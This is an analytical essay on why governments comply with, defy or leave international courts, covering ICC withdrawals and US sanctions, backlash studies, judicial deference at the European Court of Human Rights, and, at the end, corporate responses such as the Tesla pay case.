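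The reply about territory is convincing for ordinary suspects. A country can try a foreign soldier who commits murder on its soil, so handing that power to an international court is not obviously unfair. The reply is less convincing for Netanyahu and Putin, because national courts normally cannot try another country's serving leader, and a state cannot easily hand over a power it lacks. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) reports that even some diplomats from member states said privately that the court's power over the leaders of non-members could be clarified.

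The departing governments mostly complain of selective justice. Chad made the most detailed case, saying that nine of the court's 13 investigations concerned African countries, as did the cases of six of its seven detainees. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims' Access to Justice* counters that prosecutors have expanded their work well beyond Africa. It lists six investigations elsewhere, two more than Chad counted, and cites the warrants for Russian and Israeli leaders. The coalition accepts that selectivity is a fair concern but wants members to raise it in the court's Assembly, where they have a vote.

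Chad's point about detainees is still partly valid, since a warrant for Putin does not put him in custody. But this complaint is nearly the opposite of Rubio's. The Sahel governments call the court a tool of imperialism, while the United States wants it to leave alone countries with competent courts, by which it means itself and Israel, so a reform that satisfied Rubio would make the court look more selective to Chad.

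In *The ICC Has Real Flaws* (2026), John Bellinger, who was the State Department's legal adviser under Condoleezza Rice, calls the court seriously and possibly irreconcilably flawed. He still rejects the campaign against it and opposes dismantling it without an alternative.

### How the court's supporters have responded

The withdrawals have cost the ICC little money. Ten donors provide around 70% of its budget, and the three largest, Japan, Germany and France, still support it. They joined Britain, Canada, Denmark, Italy and the Netherlands in condemning the October sanctions, according to JNS's *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026).

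Losing access to banks and software would do far more damage. After Microsoft reportedly cancelled Khan's email account in 2025, the ICC began moving to a European provider. It has since paid staff part of their salaries in advance, and Japan has paid its annual contribution early, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026). Diplomats are discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the court's funds. Human Rights Watch and others want the EU to activate its blocking statute, a law meant to protect European companies from foreign sanctions, but the EU had not done so by late November. Opponents of the sanctions have also filed seven lawsuits against them in American courts.

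The court's members moved their 2026 Assembly from New York to The Hague because American sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants away. The Assembly opened on 30 November, the same day that former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte's trial began.

Other great powers have also backed the campaign. According to Human Rights Watch, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States adopted a declaration at a summit in November in which they stressed state consent and officials' immunity and warned the ICC and similar bodies not to "abuse their jurisdiction".

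Some members want to negotiate. Before the Assembly, diplomats circulated ideas such as narrowing the court's jurisdiction and exempting sitting heads of state. One diplomat mentioned an exemption for soldiers on international missions, which would cover American troops. Human rights groups oppose any such bargain, and diplomats did not expect the Assembly to agree on reforms. The American deadline also leaves little time for a formal amendment. Two-thirds of the members must approve an amendment to the Rome Statute before it goes to ratification, and Infokava reports an estimate that a vote could not happen before December 2027, eight months after the Treasury's licences expire.

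## Why do some governments accept adverse rulings while others defy or leave?

Most governments that lose a case do not go as far as the United States has against the ICC. Some pay compensation or redraw a border, some ignore the ruling, and a few leave. Lawyers and political scientists usually explain the difference by how much each response would harm the government. This explains a good deal, but it does not easily explain why some governments defy rulings that would do them little harm and accept others that harm them more.

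### What defiance costs

Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, did much to develop the explanation that governments weigh the consequences of defying a ruling. As he notes in a 2008 article, *International Tribunals*, international courts cannot seize a loser's property. A government that disobeys still faces three possible harms. Its reputation may suffer, so that other governments trust its promises less. They may stop keeping their own side of a bargain (a loss of reciprocity), or retaliate, for example with tariffs, even if this hurts them too.

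Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, focus on a government's ability to use courts in future disputes. A government that routinely ignores judgments cannot credibly propose to settle its next dispute in court, because nobody would expect it to accept defeat. They conclude that a government will comply if it would lose less by complying than by giving up the future use of courts.

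An invented example puts these losses together. The units are arbitrary and could stand for money, votes or anything else the government cares about.

| | No gain at home | Defiance is popular at home |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | 10 | 10 |
| Damage to reputation | 4 | 4 |
| Retaliation | 3 | 3 |
| Lost future use of the court | 5 | 5 |
| Domestic gain from defiance | 0 | 4 |
| Net cost of defiance | 12 | 8 |
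| Decision | Comply | Defy |

The ruling and the foreign reaction are the same in both columns. The government changes its decision only because defying the judges can win it support at home.

The threat of retaliation also varies a lot between cases, because it depends on someone having the means and the motive to retaliate. Posner and Yoo cite economist Chad Bown's study of trade disputes from 1973 to 1998, which found that complaints increased trade more when the complaining country bought a large share of the other side's exports and could therefore hurt it. Governments have less reason to retaliate when a country defies a ruling in favor of a prisoner. No foreign government loses money when Turkey keeps Osman Kavala in jail, and those that object can each leave sanctions to the others.

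Reputation is harder to measure, and a single score for it may be misleading. Other governments may distrust a country on human rights and still sign trade deals with it, or blame the current leader and wait for the next one. Being able to use a court later matters little to a government that never brings cases.

Complying can also be less of a sacrifice than it looks. Posner and Yoo point out that both sides in a border dispute may prefer any of a range of possible lines to continued conflict. If the judges choose a line within that range, the loser gives up some land but ends the dispute. This may be why governments have often carried out boundary rulings they at first resented, as Nigeria did over Bakassi.

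### When does leaving pay?

A government thinking of leaving has to compare an immediate loss with benefits spread over many years. Suppose, in another invented example, that staying under a court causes a government a net loss of 1 a year, which is the expected harm from losing cases minus the value of being able to sue others. The government cares about next year only 0.9 times as much as this year, the year after 0.81 times as much, and so on. The total loss from staying forever is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. If leaving takes effect immediately and causes a loss of 8 now through criticism and reduced goodwill, the government gains 2 by leaving.

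With a three-year notice period, the government still bears the first three years' costs, which total 2.71. Leaving now saves it only 7.29, less than the 8 it would pay to leave, so it stays.

On these numbers, shorter notice periods would not have stopped the government from leaving. One year's notice, as the Pact of Bogotá and the African Court require, reduces the saving to 9, and two years' notice reduces it to 8.1.

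The result also depends on when the government suffers the loss of 8. If critics waited until the exit took effect, that loss would shrink with the delay too, to about 5.83, and the government would leave. So a notice period deters exit only if much of the loss comes with the announcement. This is plausible for bad publicity, and it would matter equally for an AI developer that had to give notice before ending an outside evaluator's access. Opponents can add to the loss by suing during the notice period, as they did with Colombia and Benin. But a leader who gains 1 in popularity on the day of the announcement would lose only 7 overall and would leave despite the three years' notice.

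*The Cost of Credibility* (Guzman, 2002) argues that governments accept a court's jurisdiction in advance, even though they might regret it, because a compulsory court clause increases the penalty for breaking a treaty. This makes the parties more likely to keep the treaty and their promises easier to believe. But if a party breaks the treaty anyway, the clause leaves the parties jointly worse off, because losses such as damage to one country's reputation do not compensate the other. Guzman uses this to explain why most international agreements have no such clause.

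### Expensive rulings and cheap ones

The difficulty of carrying out a ruling partly explains why governments rebel against it, and Russia's reaction to the Yukos judgment fits this explanation well. Voeten (2019), in *Populism and Backlashes against International Courts*, recounts that when Russia lost in the European Court of Human Rights, it had long paid compensation but left the offending policies unchanged. Then the court awarded about $2.5 billion to shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had broken up. Russia passed a law letting its own courts decide whether the country had to carry out such judgments, and they found no reason to comply with this one.

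Even in this case, cost was not the only grievance. The European court had already become controversial in Russia in 2012, when it ruled that the army could not deny servicemen the parental leave that servicewomen received. That ruling cost far less than $2.5 billion, but it involved how Russians thought about men, women and the army.

Investment disputes provide more evidence that cost affects how governments respond to adverse rulings. Many treaties let foreign investors take a government to arbitration, often at the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID. Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela all left ICSID after large awards against them. Research that Voeten cites found that governments were more likely to renegotiate their investment treaties after losing more cases.

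Other governments in a similar position stayed. Mexico has been ordered to pay large awards but remains in the system. China and Germany responded to unfavourable rulings by strengthening their protections for investors. Italy has lost more than twice as many cases as Britain in the European Court of Human Rights, but when Voeten wrote, Britain, not Italy, had threatened to leave.

Britain resisted the 2005 ruling on prisoners' votes, although it would have been easy to carry out. Earlier judgments on Northern Ireland and on gay people in the armed forces had caused no comparable resistance. In 2011 MPs voted by 234 to 22 against relaxing the ban on prisoners voting. The prime minister, David Cameron, said the idea of giving any prisoner the vote made him "physically ill".

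One can defend the cost account by adding political costs to the financial ones, as the invented example did with its domestic gain of 4. Voeten accepts this but warns that the reasoning can become circular. If politicians' rage is the only evidence that a ruling was politically costly, the cost cannot explain the rage. The account needs a way to predict which rulings will provoke it.

### Populism and Voeten's 28 cases

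Voeten proposes looking at what politicians were already campaigning about. Populists claim to speak for a pure people against a corrupt elite, and usually single out some groups as undeserving, such as landowners, foreign companies, immigrants or criminals. International courts often have to protect these groups' rights. When a ruling favours one of them, a populist leader can use it to win support. The leader can also reject the court itself, on the grounds that unelected foreign judges are overruling the people.

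Voeten searched the academic literature for backlashes since 1990 and found 28, against 11 international bodies. He counted government actions meant to curb a court's formal authority, either in general, as Zimbabwe did with the southern African tribunal, or over one country, as Rwanda did by withdrawing its declaration at the African Court. He also counted concrete reform proposals and credible threats to leave, even if they failed. He left out hostile speeches, temporary suspensions during emergencies, and attacks by non-member governments, such as the first Trump administration's campaign against the ICC.

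This definition is broader than the one in *Backlash against international courts* (2018), which reserves "backlash" for criticism that leads to major institutional reform or to a court's destruction, and calls milder attempts to influence a court's rulings "pushback". Under the narrower definition, several of Voeten's cases, including Britain's threats to leave the European Court of Human Rights, would hardly qualify as backlash.

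Leaders whom scholars widely regard as populist began 18 of the 28 backlashes, or 64%. Sources disagreed about whether Uhuru Kenyatta in Kenya, Vladimir Putin in Russia, and David Cameron and Theresa May in Britain were populist. Voeten classified all four as not populist, which lowers the share.

The individual cases are more persuasive than the percentage. Robert Mugabe could have ignored the tribunal's ruling on white-owned farms, because by then Zimbabwe's courts would not have enforced it, but he targeted the tribunal itself. Hugo Chávez had a similar option in 2012, when the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Venezuela had treated an imprisoned anti-government militant inhumanely. Venezuela's constitutional court, which Chávez had filled with sympathetic judges, had already decided that it could declare such rulings unenforceable, but he still withdrew the country from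 the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. A leader who considered only the burden of complying would have preferred to disobey quietly in both cases.

Both leaders had also taken control of their domestic courts before they turned against the international one. This fits poorly with a rival theory that governments accept international courts to make up for weak courts at home. On that theory, a government that has just weakened its own courts should need international ones more, to reassure investors.

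The Inter-American Court's rulings in favour of indigenous land rights annoyed local elites, and governments did not always obey them. But no populist movement had been mobilising against indigenous people, and no backlash followed.

Populists have had less success in changing courts than in leaving them. Rafael Correa of Ecuador wanted to move the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights out of Washington and limit outside funding for its work on free speech. He got little support beyond Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua, whose leaders were also left-wing populists. Britain used its chairmanship of the Council of Europe in 2012 to seek limits on the European Court of Human Rights, but got only a much milder declaration. Leaders who claim to defend the people from foreign judges tend to have different enemies, so they find it hard to agree on a reform.

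The theory fits some exits poorly. Voeten thinks Burundi and Kenya clearly campaigned against the ICC out of self-interest, because they faced the threat of prosecution. He also notes that the populist objection may not apply to courts that mainly settle disputes between states, because a country cannot settle a dispute with its neighbour by a domestic vote. This limits what the study can explain about the ICJ.

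### What a list of backlashes leaves out

Voeten calls the 64% figure purely descriptive because his list contains only governments that attacked courts. The figure does not show that populists are more likely than other leaders to do so. One would also need to know how many populists lost cases and did nothing.

Suppose that governments received 280 unwelcome rulings in the period and that 28 led to a backlash. These totals are invented, apart from the 28:

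| Rulings against populist-led governments | Rulings against others | Backlash rate, populists | Backlash rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 70 | 210 | 26% | 5% |

Populists begin 18 of the 28 backlashes in both rows. They are no more likely than non-populists to attack courts in the top row, but about five times as likely in the bottom row. Nobody has the figures that would show which row is closer to the truth, and they would be hard to collect because the number of courts that can judge a country varies greatly.

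The labels may also be partly circular, because scholars may be more likely to call a leader populist after he has attacked a court. Voeten left out speeches partly to avoid a related bias, since critical remarks by populists attract more attention than the same remarks by others. But a leader's attacks on a court could still affect how Voeten's sources describe him.

### Do voters object to foreign judges or to the rulings?

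A government gains at home from defying a court only if voters approve. British politicians thought theirs did, and surveys suggested they were right. In 1996, 71% of the public supported the European Court of Human Rights, while in 2011 only 24% agreed that Britain should remain a member. The questions differed, so the fall may have been smaller than it looks. The polls also can't show why people objected. They may have resented foreign judges overruling British ones, or just disliked the thought of murderers voting.

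*Sovereignty, Substance, and Public Support for European Courts' Human Rights Rulings* (Madsen, Mayoral and colleagues, 2021) separated these motives with survey experiments in early 2020, using around 3,000 people in each of Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Each person read about an invented case involving a foreign criminal facing deportation, someone fined for burning a Quran, or a homeowner facing eviction at a bank's request. The researchers randomly varied whether the individual won and whether a European court agreed with the national court or overruled it. They then asked whether people agreed with the decision, whether the authorities should implement it, and whether their country should keep accepting the authority of European courts.

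Who won mattered a great deal. The table shows how many percentage points the share of people answering yes changed when the individual won rather than lost.

| Case | Agree with the decision | Implement it | Keep accepting European courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deportation | −46 | −8.5 | −10.4 |
| Quran burning | −22 | −4.2 | −5.3 |
| Eviction | +24 | +5.5 | +6.1 |

Which court had the last word mattered much less. When the European court overruled the national one in the deportation case, agreement and support for implementation each fell by less than four points. The effect was somewhat larger in the Quran case and absent in the eviction case. Overruling a national court did not reduce people's acceptance of European courts in any of the three cases. In Denmark and the United Kingdom, support for implementation fell by 5 and 3.8 points respectively, averaged over the deportation and Quran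 cases.

People who identified only with their own nation were much less favourable to European courts to begin with, but being overruled by one bothered them no more than it bothered others. They reacted more strongly to the outcome. A win for the foreigner reduced their support for implementation, and for the courts' authority, by 7.5 points more than it did among others. They were also less willing to implement a purely national decision that let the foreigner stay.

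The results support half of the theory proposed by Voeten, who was one of the researchers. Voters do turn against courts that protect people they dislike, but there is little sign that they share the principled objection to foreign judges that populist leaders express. The leaders may be using that objection to disguise a complaint about the outcome.

The gap between the first two columns of the table shows that many people who disliked a decision still thought the authorities should carry it out. This is good for courts, because a leader who assumes that an unpopular ruling makes defiance popular could be badly wrong. Yahya Jammeh of Gambia seems to have made this mistake in 2016, when he began withdrawing the country from the ICC during an election campaign and then lost.

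A March 2022 survey in Hungary, taken after a major ruling on democracy by the EU's Court of Justice, also suggests that attacking a court can be risky for a leader. *Partisanship, pragmatism, or idealism* (2025) reports that the more government supporters liked the EU, the less willing they were to back retaliation against the court. Among opposition supporters, willingness to back retaliation depended on how committed they were to the democratic norms that the ruling defended.

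For these experiments, the researchers chose cases likely to provoke strong feelings, so the findings may not apply to a fishing dispute or a tariff. Participants read one short description, whereas British newspapers and politicians criticised judges for years. The descriptions also simplified the law. In some versions, a European court reverses a national ruling that favoured the individual, although a government that loses at home cannot appeal to the European Court of Human Rights.

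### Do governments obey independent courts less?

A court's design may also affect whether governments comply. Posner and Yoo argued in 2005 that governments cooperate best with judges they control, and that independence makes international courts less effective.

A dependent tribunal is something like a traditional arbitration, in which two governments choose the arbitrators for one dispute. Arbitrators who want more work have to reach decisions that both governments can accept. Judges on a permanent court have fixed terms and hear cases whether or not the parties trust them, so they have more freedom to follow their own ideals or favour the interests of other states. If they do this too often, governments will ignore their rulings or leave the court.

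Their best-known evidence concerns the ICJ, which is more or less dependent according to how a case arrives. They use a count by Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams of judgments up to 2003:

| Basis of jurisdiction | Complied | Did not comply | Not classified | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement | 12 | 2 | 1 | 86% |
| Treaty clause | 9 | 6 | 32 | 60% |
| Optional clause | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40% |

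The pattern is striking, but it rests on 39 judgments, with another 53 unclassified. It also conflicts with the studies Webb describes, which found little or no such link. Differences in how compliance is graded probably explain part of the disagreement, since this count has only two failures under special agreements since the 1940s, while Paulson found shortcomings in three such cases since 1987 alone. Posner and Yoo themselves warn that governments may save special agreements for easy or unimportant disputes.

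Their evidence on arbitration has similar problems. A catalogue of 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989 records compliance in 206 of the 220 cases with information, or 94%. If every case without information was a failure to comply, the rate would be 44%. They also praise the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments set up after the Tehran hostage crisis and which resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims. But some of Iran's money was held in a foreign bank account to pay the awards, which may explain the high compliance better than how the two governments picked the judges.

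Trade offers a cleaner comparison. Before 1995, losing governments could block rulings, but the WTO replaced that system with one that had a standing appeals body. Defendants complied fully with 54% of 68 adverse rulings between 1980 and 1994, and with 73% of 41 under the WTO up to 2000, though the difference is not statistically significant. When settlements are also counted, the share of complaints that won full concessions rose from 38% to 66%. Posner and Yoo suspect that governments brought the easiest cases first after trade law expanded to cover services and intellectual property. They may be right, but the figures don't support the idea that independence did harm.

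Helfer and Slaughter (2005) replied to Posner and Yoo in the same journal with *Why States Create International Tribunals*. They objected that Posner and Yoo were attacking a claim nobody had made, since Helfer and Slaughter's earlier work had listed independence as one of thirteen factors in a court's success. They also identified fifteen international courts missing from the analysis, all independent by Posner and Yoo's own criteria. They pointed out that the three bodies scoring highest for both independence and effectiveness in Posner and Yoo's table were the European Union's Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the WTO's Appellate Body. Posner and Yoo had set aside the two European courts because they attributed those courts' success to Europe's political and economic unity.

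Helfer and Slaughter's main argument is that governments would have stopped creating and using independent courts if those courts served them badly. Instead, more than 80% of the cases that international courts had heard by 2002 came in the preceding 13 years. Helfer and Slaughter explain this with a theory of "constrained independence", in which governments accept independent judges because this makes their promises more credible, then limit the judges in subtler ways, such as through appointments and political pressure.

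The number of courts and cases is weak evidence of effectiveness, though. Growth was greatest at the two European courts, and Helfer and Slaughter concede that nobody yet knew whether the newer courts would work. Posner and Yoo explained the new courts differently, arguing that politicians set up courts in the hopeful years after a great conflict, including the Cold War, and that these courts are tested when normal politics returns.

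Events since 2005 don't fully support either side. The WTO's Appellate Body, one of Helfer and Slaughter's three best examples, stopped working in 2019 because the United States objected to how its judges used their freedom, much as Posner and Yoo would have predicted. But most WTO members wanted it back, and many have joined a substitute.

The African Court is a harder case for Helfer and Slaughter's argument. They argue that courts work better when private people can sue, because rulings then give lawyers, activists and judges inside a country something to use against their own government. This often happened in Europe, but in Africa five governments left to escape the cases that private people brought. Helfer and Slaughter had warned that the European courts depended partly on democratic governments and on national courts committed to the rule of law, conditions that other regions could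 not quickly copy. Where a president controls the national courts, few people in the country have the power to enforce a ruling for an opposition leader.

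## Do threats from governments change how judges decide?

If judges expect a government to defy their court or leave it, they may rule more cautiously. The government then gets much of what it wanted without doing either, and the court's compliance record may even improve.

A hypothetical example shows how little pressure a government may need to change a ruling. Suppose a judge values a broad ruling at 10 if the government obeys it, and a narrow ruling, which the government is sure to obey, at 6. If the government defies the broad ruling, the court loses authority worth 10. With a 10% chance of defiance, the broad ruling is worth an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the judge chooses it. With a 30% chance, it is worth only 4, so the judge rules narrowly. If the government can raise the judge's estimate from 10% to 30% by complaining loudly, it gets the narrow ruling it wants without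 carrying out any threat.

Ruling cautiously also has risks. *Backlash and discretion* (Schroeder 2019) models a court that can avoid provoking a backlash by giving politicians vague instructions instead of specific ones, but they may then ignore the spirit of its ruling.

Judges rarely admit that government threats affect their decisions, and a narrow ruling may be the right reading of the law. Researchers therefore look for changes in rulings after governments complain.

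### Brighton and the other reform conferences

The European Court of Human Rights is a good court for studying this question, because it decides many cases and its member states criticised it on known dates. They held five conferences on its future between 2010 and 2018. Much of the argument was about subsidiarity, the principle that national authorities have the main responsibility for protecting rights, and the margin of appreciation, the discretion the Court leaves them in doing so.

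Britain, which hosted the Brighton conference in April 2012, wanted to turn these principles into firm rules of deference. It got a mild declaration and a treaty amendment, Protocol 15, which added both principles to the Convention's preamble when it took effect in 2021. According to the official commentary, the amendment is meant to be consistent with the Court's existing doctrine. Denmark tried again in Copenhagen in 2018. A leaked draft said the Court should not act as an "immigration appeals tribunal", but the final declaration left this out.

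*The Failure to Destroy the Authority of the European Court* (Stone Sweet, Sandholtz and Andenas) concludes that critics of the European Court of Human Rights failed and never posed a credible threat, because only a minority of governments wanted to curb the Court and amending the Convention requires unanimity. This is persuasive about the Court's formal powers, but a single government can refuse to comply, or leave, without anyone else's agreement, so the judges still had reason to worry. *Judicial avoidance at the European Court of Human Rights* (Jackson, 2022) describes "heated rhetoric and implicit threats" around the 2012 Brighton conference on the Court's future.

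### Deportation cases after 2011

The most detailed test concerns Article 3 of the Convention, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without exception. It also forbids governments to send people to a country where they risk such treatment, a rule known as non-refoulement. In January 2011 the Court ruled against Belgium for returning an asylum seeker to Greece. At a conference in Izmir that April, Sweden, Slovakia, Turkey and Russia complained about the Court's role in asylum and immigration cases. The conference's joint declaration asked the Court not to intervene where national procedures were fair, "except in the most exceptional circumstances".

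Yildiz and Yüksel (2025), in *International Courts and Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash*, sorted 6,430 Article 3 claims, decided between 1967 and 2023, into 17 types. They read the conference documents and found that governments had singled out only one type, non-refoulement. They compared how often the Court found a violation in the 325 non-refoulement claims and in the others, before and after 2011. The violation rate for non-refoulement fell by about 27 percentage points relative to the other claims. The effect was clear for six or seven years.

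The 27 points are the difference between two changes, not the fall in the rate for deportation claims alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Court found violations in 65% of deportation claims before Izmir and 55% afterwards, while the rate for other claims rose from 75% to 92%. The first rate fell by 10 points and the second rose by 17, a difference of 27. Attributing all of this difference to the criticism assumes that the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In the real data, too, the rate for other claims rose while the rate for deportation claims fell.

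The comparison rules out anything that affected all Article 3 claims equally, such as a general change in how strict the judges were, but not something else that affected only deportation cases around 2011. For example, governments might have started treating asylum seekers better. Yildiz and Yüksel have no direct measure of this, but they point out that European asylum policies mostly became harsher. They also consider whether governments were settling the cases they expected to lose, but this is unlikely to explain the result because older member states such as France and Germany settle only 8% of their cases, compared with 24% for newer ones.

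The January 2011 ruling is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. It may have encouraged lawyers to bring weaker claims, or led governments to abandon the deportations they were most likely to lose in court. Either change would lower the violation rate even if no judge was intimidated.

### Why established democracies seem to benefit

An earlier study by Øyvind Stiansen and Erik Voeten examined which governments gained, using the Court's case law up to mid-2016 and treating a finding of no violation as a sign of deference. According to Yildiz and Yüksel, it presents compelling evidence that the Court had become more deferential to the established democracies of western Europe. Voeten adds in *The ECtHR’s Coping Strategy* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that this was especially true of those that had been vocal at the conferences.

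One explanation is that the Court has more to lose if these countries turn against it, because they have traditionally been its strongest supporters. Another is that the Court now asks whether national judges and parliaments properly considered the right at stake, and defers if they did. Established democracies pass this test more often, so they would benefit even if the judges applied it equally to all countries.

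The deportation study gives some support to the second explanation, but the fit is poor. Violation findings fell more for countries with a strong rule of law as friendly or neutral briefs from other governments accumulated on an issue. After Izmir, however, Yildiz and Yüksel could not find an additional benefit for established democracies, possibly because they had too few cases. The drop also appeared in weaker democracies, at least for a few years. Governments that had complained did no better than those that had kept quiet, which is hard to reconcile with Voeten's summary. The two studies cover different sets of cases, which may be the only reason their results differ.

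### Has the Court abandoned its own precedents?

Dissenting judges provide a different kind of evidence, because they know the case law and have seen how their colleagues reached a decision. Helfer and Voeten (2022), in *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe*, searched nearly 400 Grand Chamber judgments for separate opinions accusing the majority of quietly dropping earlier protections. The Grand Chamber is the 17-judge panel that hears the most important cases. Such opinions accompanied 24% of its judgments between 1999 and 2005 and 40% between 2012 and 2018. The increase remained after they allowed for the possibility that cases had become more contentious.

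Helfer and Voeten acknowledge that a dissenter may exaggerate to sharpen a criticism or to invite new cases. Stone Sweet and colleagues therefore read the judgments themselves. Among the 23 they thought most likely to show a retreat, they found only one that did, a 2014 decision upholding France's ban on face coverings in public. One of the three researchers disagreed that this decision was a retreat.

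The two teams also disagree about how to read some of the dissents. Stone Sweet and colleagues found no judge in a 2016 case about Danish family reunification rules who accused the majority of overturning a precedent. They did agree that five of the dissenters in *Animal Defenders* (2013) suggested that the majority had overruled a 2001 judgment against Switzerland. In that case, the Grand Chamber upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television by nine votes to eight. But Stone Sweet and colleagues thought the majority was choosing between the 2001 judgment and a later, conflicting one.

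Stone Sweet and colleagues use a demanding test, because they do not count a refusal to extend a right as a retreat. In 2010 the Grand Chamber declined to recognise a right to abortion in a case against Ireland, although most European countries allowed abortion and the Court usually gives such a consensus considerable weight. It ordered Ireland only to make its existing, very limited right effective. Stone Sweet and colleagues accept that the judges were avoiding the most controversial question, and say that rulings of this type let the Court avoid decisions that a majority of the judges think "would harm the institution". They therefore concede much of what the theory of judicial restraint predicts. There is little evidence that the Court has reversed itself, but rather better evidence that it sometimes declines to extend rights.

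### When governments write to the judges

Governments can also send their views to a court in cases they are not party to. In 2009 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that Italy could not require crucifixes in state school classrooms. No other government had taken part. Italy then took the case to the Grand Chamber, where ten governments filed submissions supporting it, and won in 2011. Yildiz and Yüksel report that some judges later mentioned pressure from member states as a factor.

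The best-known statistical work of this kind concerns a different court, the European Union's Court of Justice. Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla argued in 2008 that the positions of EU governments constrain its rulings. In a later book, Carrubba and Gabel found that the Court was more likely to rule against a government when more of the other governments filed briefs against it and fewer filed briefs supporting it. They argue that this is because the judges learn from the briefs whether other governments would back a ruling and comply with it.

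But a brief also contains legal arguments. If eight governments oppose Italy and one supports it, Italy may have the weaker case. The judges would then side with the eight because they were right, and the statistics would look the same. Stone Sweet and colleagues add that the 2008 article gave no example of a ruling that governments had constrained. They also think a 2012 reply refuted the article, but they are not neutral on this point because Alec Stone Sweet co-wrote the reply.

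A fairer test would be whether briefs matter more when governments could easily change the law in response to a ruling, because that changes the threat but not the legal arguments. Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin did find that the risk of such an override influences the EU court. The objection is also weaker against the Izmir evidence, because ministers were complaining about a whole class of cases rather than arguing one of them. But more than ten briefs on deportation had also accumulated by 2010, and Yildiz and Yüksel cannot separate their effect from that of the conference.

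### The International Court of Justice after 1986

Aloysius Llamzon suggests that something similar happened at the ICJ after the United States walked out of the Nicaragua case. He observed in 2008 that no government had openly defied a final judgment since then. Webb quotes him as attributing this largely to the Court's "more circumspect attitude towards its own jurisdiction", though he said he was only speculating. If the judges declined the cases most likely to end in defiance, governments would defy fewer of their judgments.

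Heather Jones (2012) attributed the same record to events outside the courtroom. She argued that international organisations and pressure from other states had made defiance more damaging to a government's reputation, and that judgments were easier to carry out when they left room for compromise.

Open defiance of the Court became rarer, but the earlier studies that Webb reviews still found poorer compliance with five judgments after the Nicaragua case. The Court's later decisions on jurisdiction don't settle which explanation of this record is right. It turned away Spain's case against Canada in 1998 and the Marshall Islands' case against Britain in 2016, but in 2016 it also accepted Nicaragua's case over Colombia's strong objections. A proper test of Llamzon's idea would compare similar objections to jurisdiction before and after 1986, but there may be too few of them.

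### The 2025 letter and the Chişinău Declaration

Migration has since become the main source of pressure on the European Court of Human Rights. In May 2025 nine governments, led by Denmark and Italy, published an open letter complaining that the Court's reading of the Convention limited their freedom to expel foreign criminals. Justice ministers met in Strasbourg that December and called for a common approach. On 15 May 2026 the foreign ministers of all 46 member states met in Chişinău, Moldova, and adopted a declaration on migration by consensus (Kanstinger 2026, *Committee of Ministers*).

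The declaration does not change the text of the Convention. According to a summary by Particle News (2026), the ministers reaffirmed the absolute ban on torture and inhuman treatment, but urged courts to consider the full context when deciding whether treatment is severe enough to fall under the ban. They said the Court should need strong reasons to override a national decision to expel someone in cases about the right to family life. They also endorsed "return hubs", centres in other countries for people whose asylum claims have failed.

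The declaration encourages the judges to follow it but does not bind them, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure on European Court*. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Council of Europe* notes that the ministers also reaffirmed that governments must obey the Court's judgments. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, called the declaration a signal of "firm support" for the Court, but critics told Reuters that it would weaken human rights protections.

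At least one of the requests is less new than it sounds, because the Court adopted the "strong reasons" test in February 2012, in a privacy case against Germany, two months before Brighton. It applied the test where national courts had weighed the competing interests using the Court's criteria. If the ministers only want the Court to keep doing this, the declaration changes little. The passage on severity could matter more, because governments have no margin of appreciation when the ban is absolute.

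### Loss of independence or a fair response?

Judges have a good democratic reason to listen to governments. The Court has expanded rights by citing changes in European law and opinion, and governments can override its interpretation only if they all agree. It would be hard to defend a court that considered such changes only when they favoured more rights. In *Animal Defenders*, the judges gave weight to how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the advertising ban, which gives other governments a reason to do the same.

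The argument is weaker for deportations. Article 3 has no exceptions, and the people who lose are asylum seekers and migrants, who usually cannot vote in the country that wants to remove them. If the Court had only been respecting careful national decisions, findings of violations should have declined mainly in countries with good procedures. They also declined elsewhere, which suggests that the criticism itself had some effect, as when an auditor softens a finding to keep a client. Some applicants now take their cases to UN committees instead.

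Restraint may not protect a court. Research by Ryan Brutger and Julia Morse found that WTO panels tended to leave issues undecided when powerful members such as the United States were losing. The United States still disabled the WTO's Appellate Body. Deference itself does little to win over the public either, since the survey experiments described earlier found that people care much more about who wins. Voeten concludes in Verfassungsblog that fear of a backlash should not stop the European Court from ruling boldly on issues where the public might approve, such as climate change. When the Court ruled against Switzerland over climate change in April 2024, a former federal judge from the Green Party called the judgment legally untenable, and a Social Democrat senator accused the Court of acting as a legislator.

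## How do firms respond to courts and arbitrators that rule against them?

A firm cannot withdraw from its own country's courts, but it can influence which court hears the next case by incorporating elsewhere or rewriting its contracts. It can also press legislators to change the law.

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, though few have their headquarters there. The choice matters because the law of the state of incorporation governs disputes between shareholders and the people who run the company. Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist court without juries, hears these disputes.

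### The ruling on Elon Musk's pay

In 2018 Tesla's directors granted Musk, the chief executive, share options in twelve instalments. Each covered 1% of the company's shares and required Tesla to meet a revenue or profit target and reach a higher market value, up to $650 billion for the last instalment. Other shareholders approved the plan with 73% of the votes cast (*In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Delaware Supreme Court, 2025). Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued on the company's behalf in what is called a derivative suit, arguing that Musk had in effect set his own pay.

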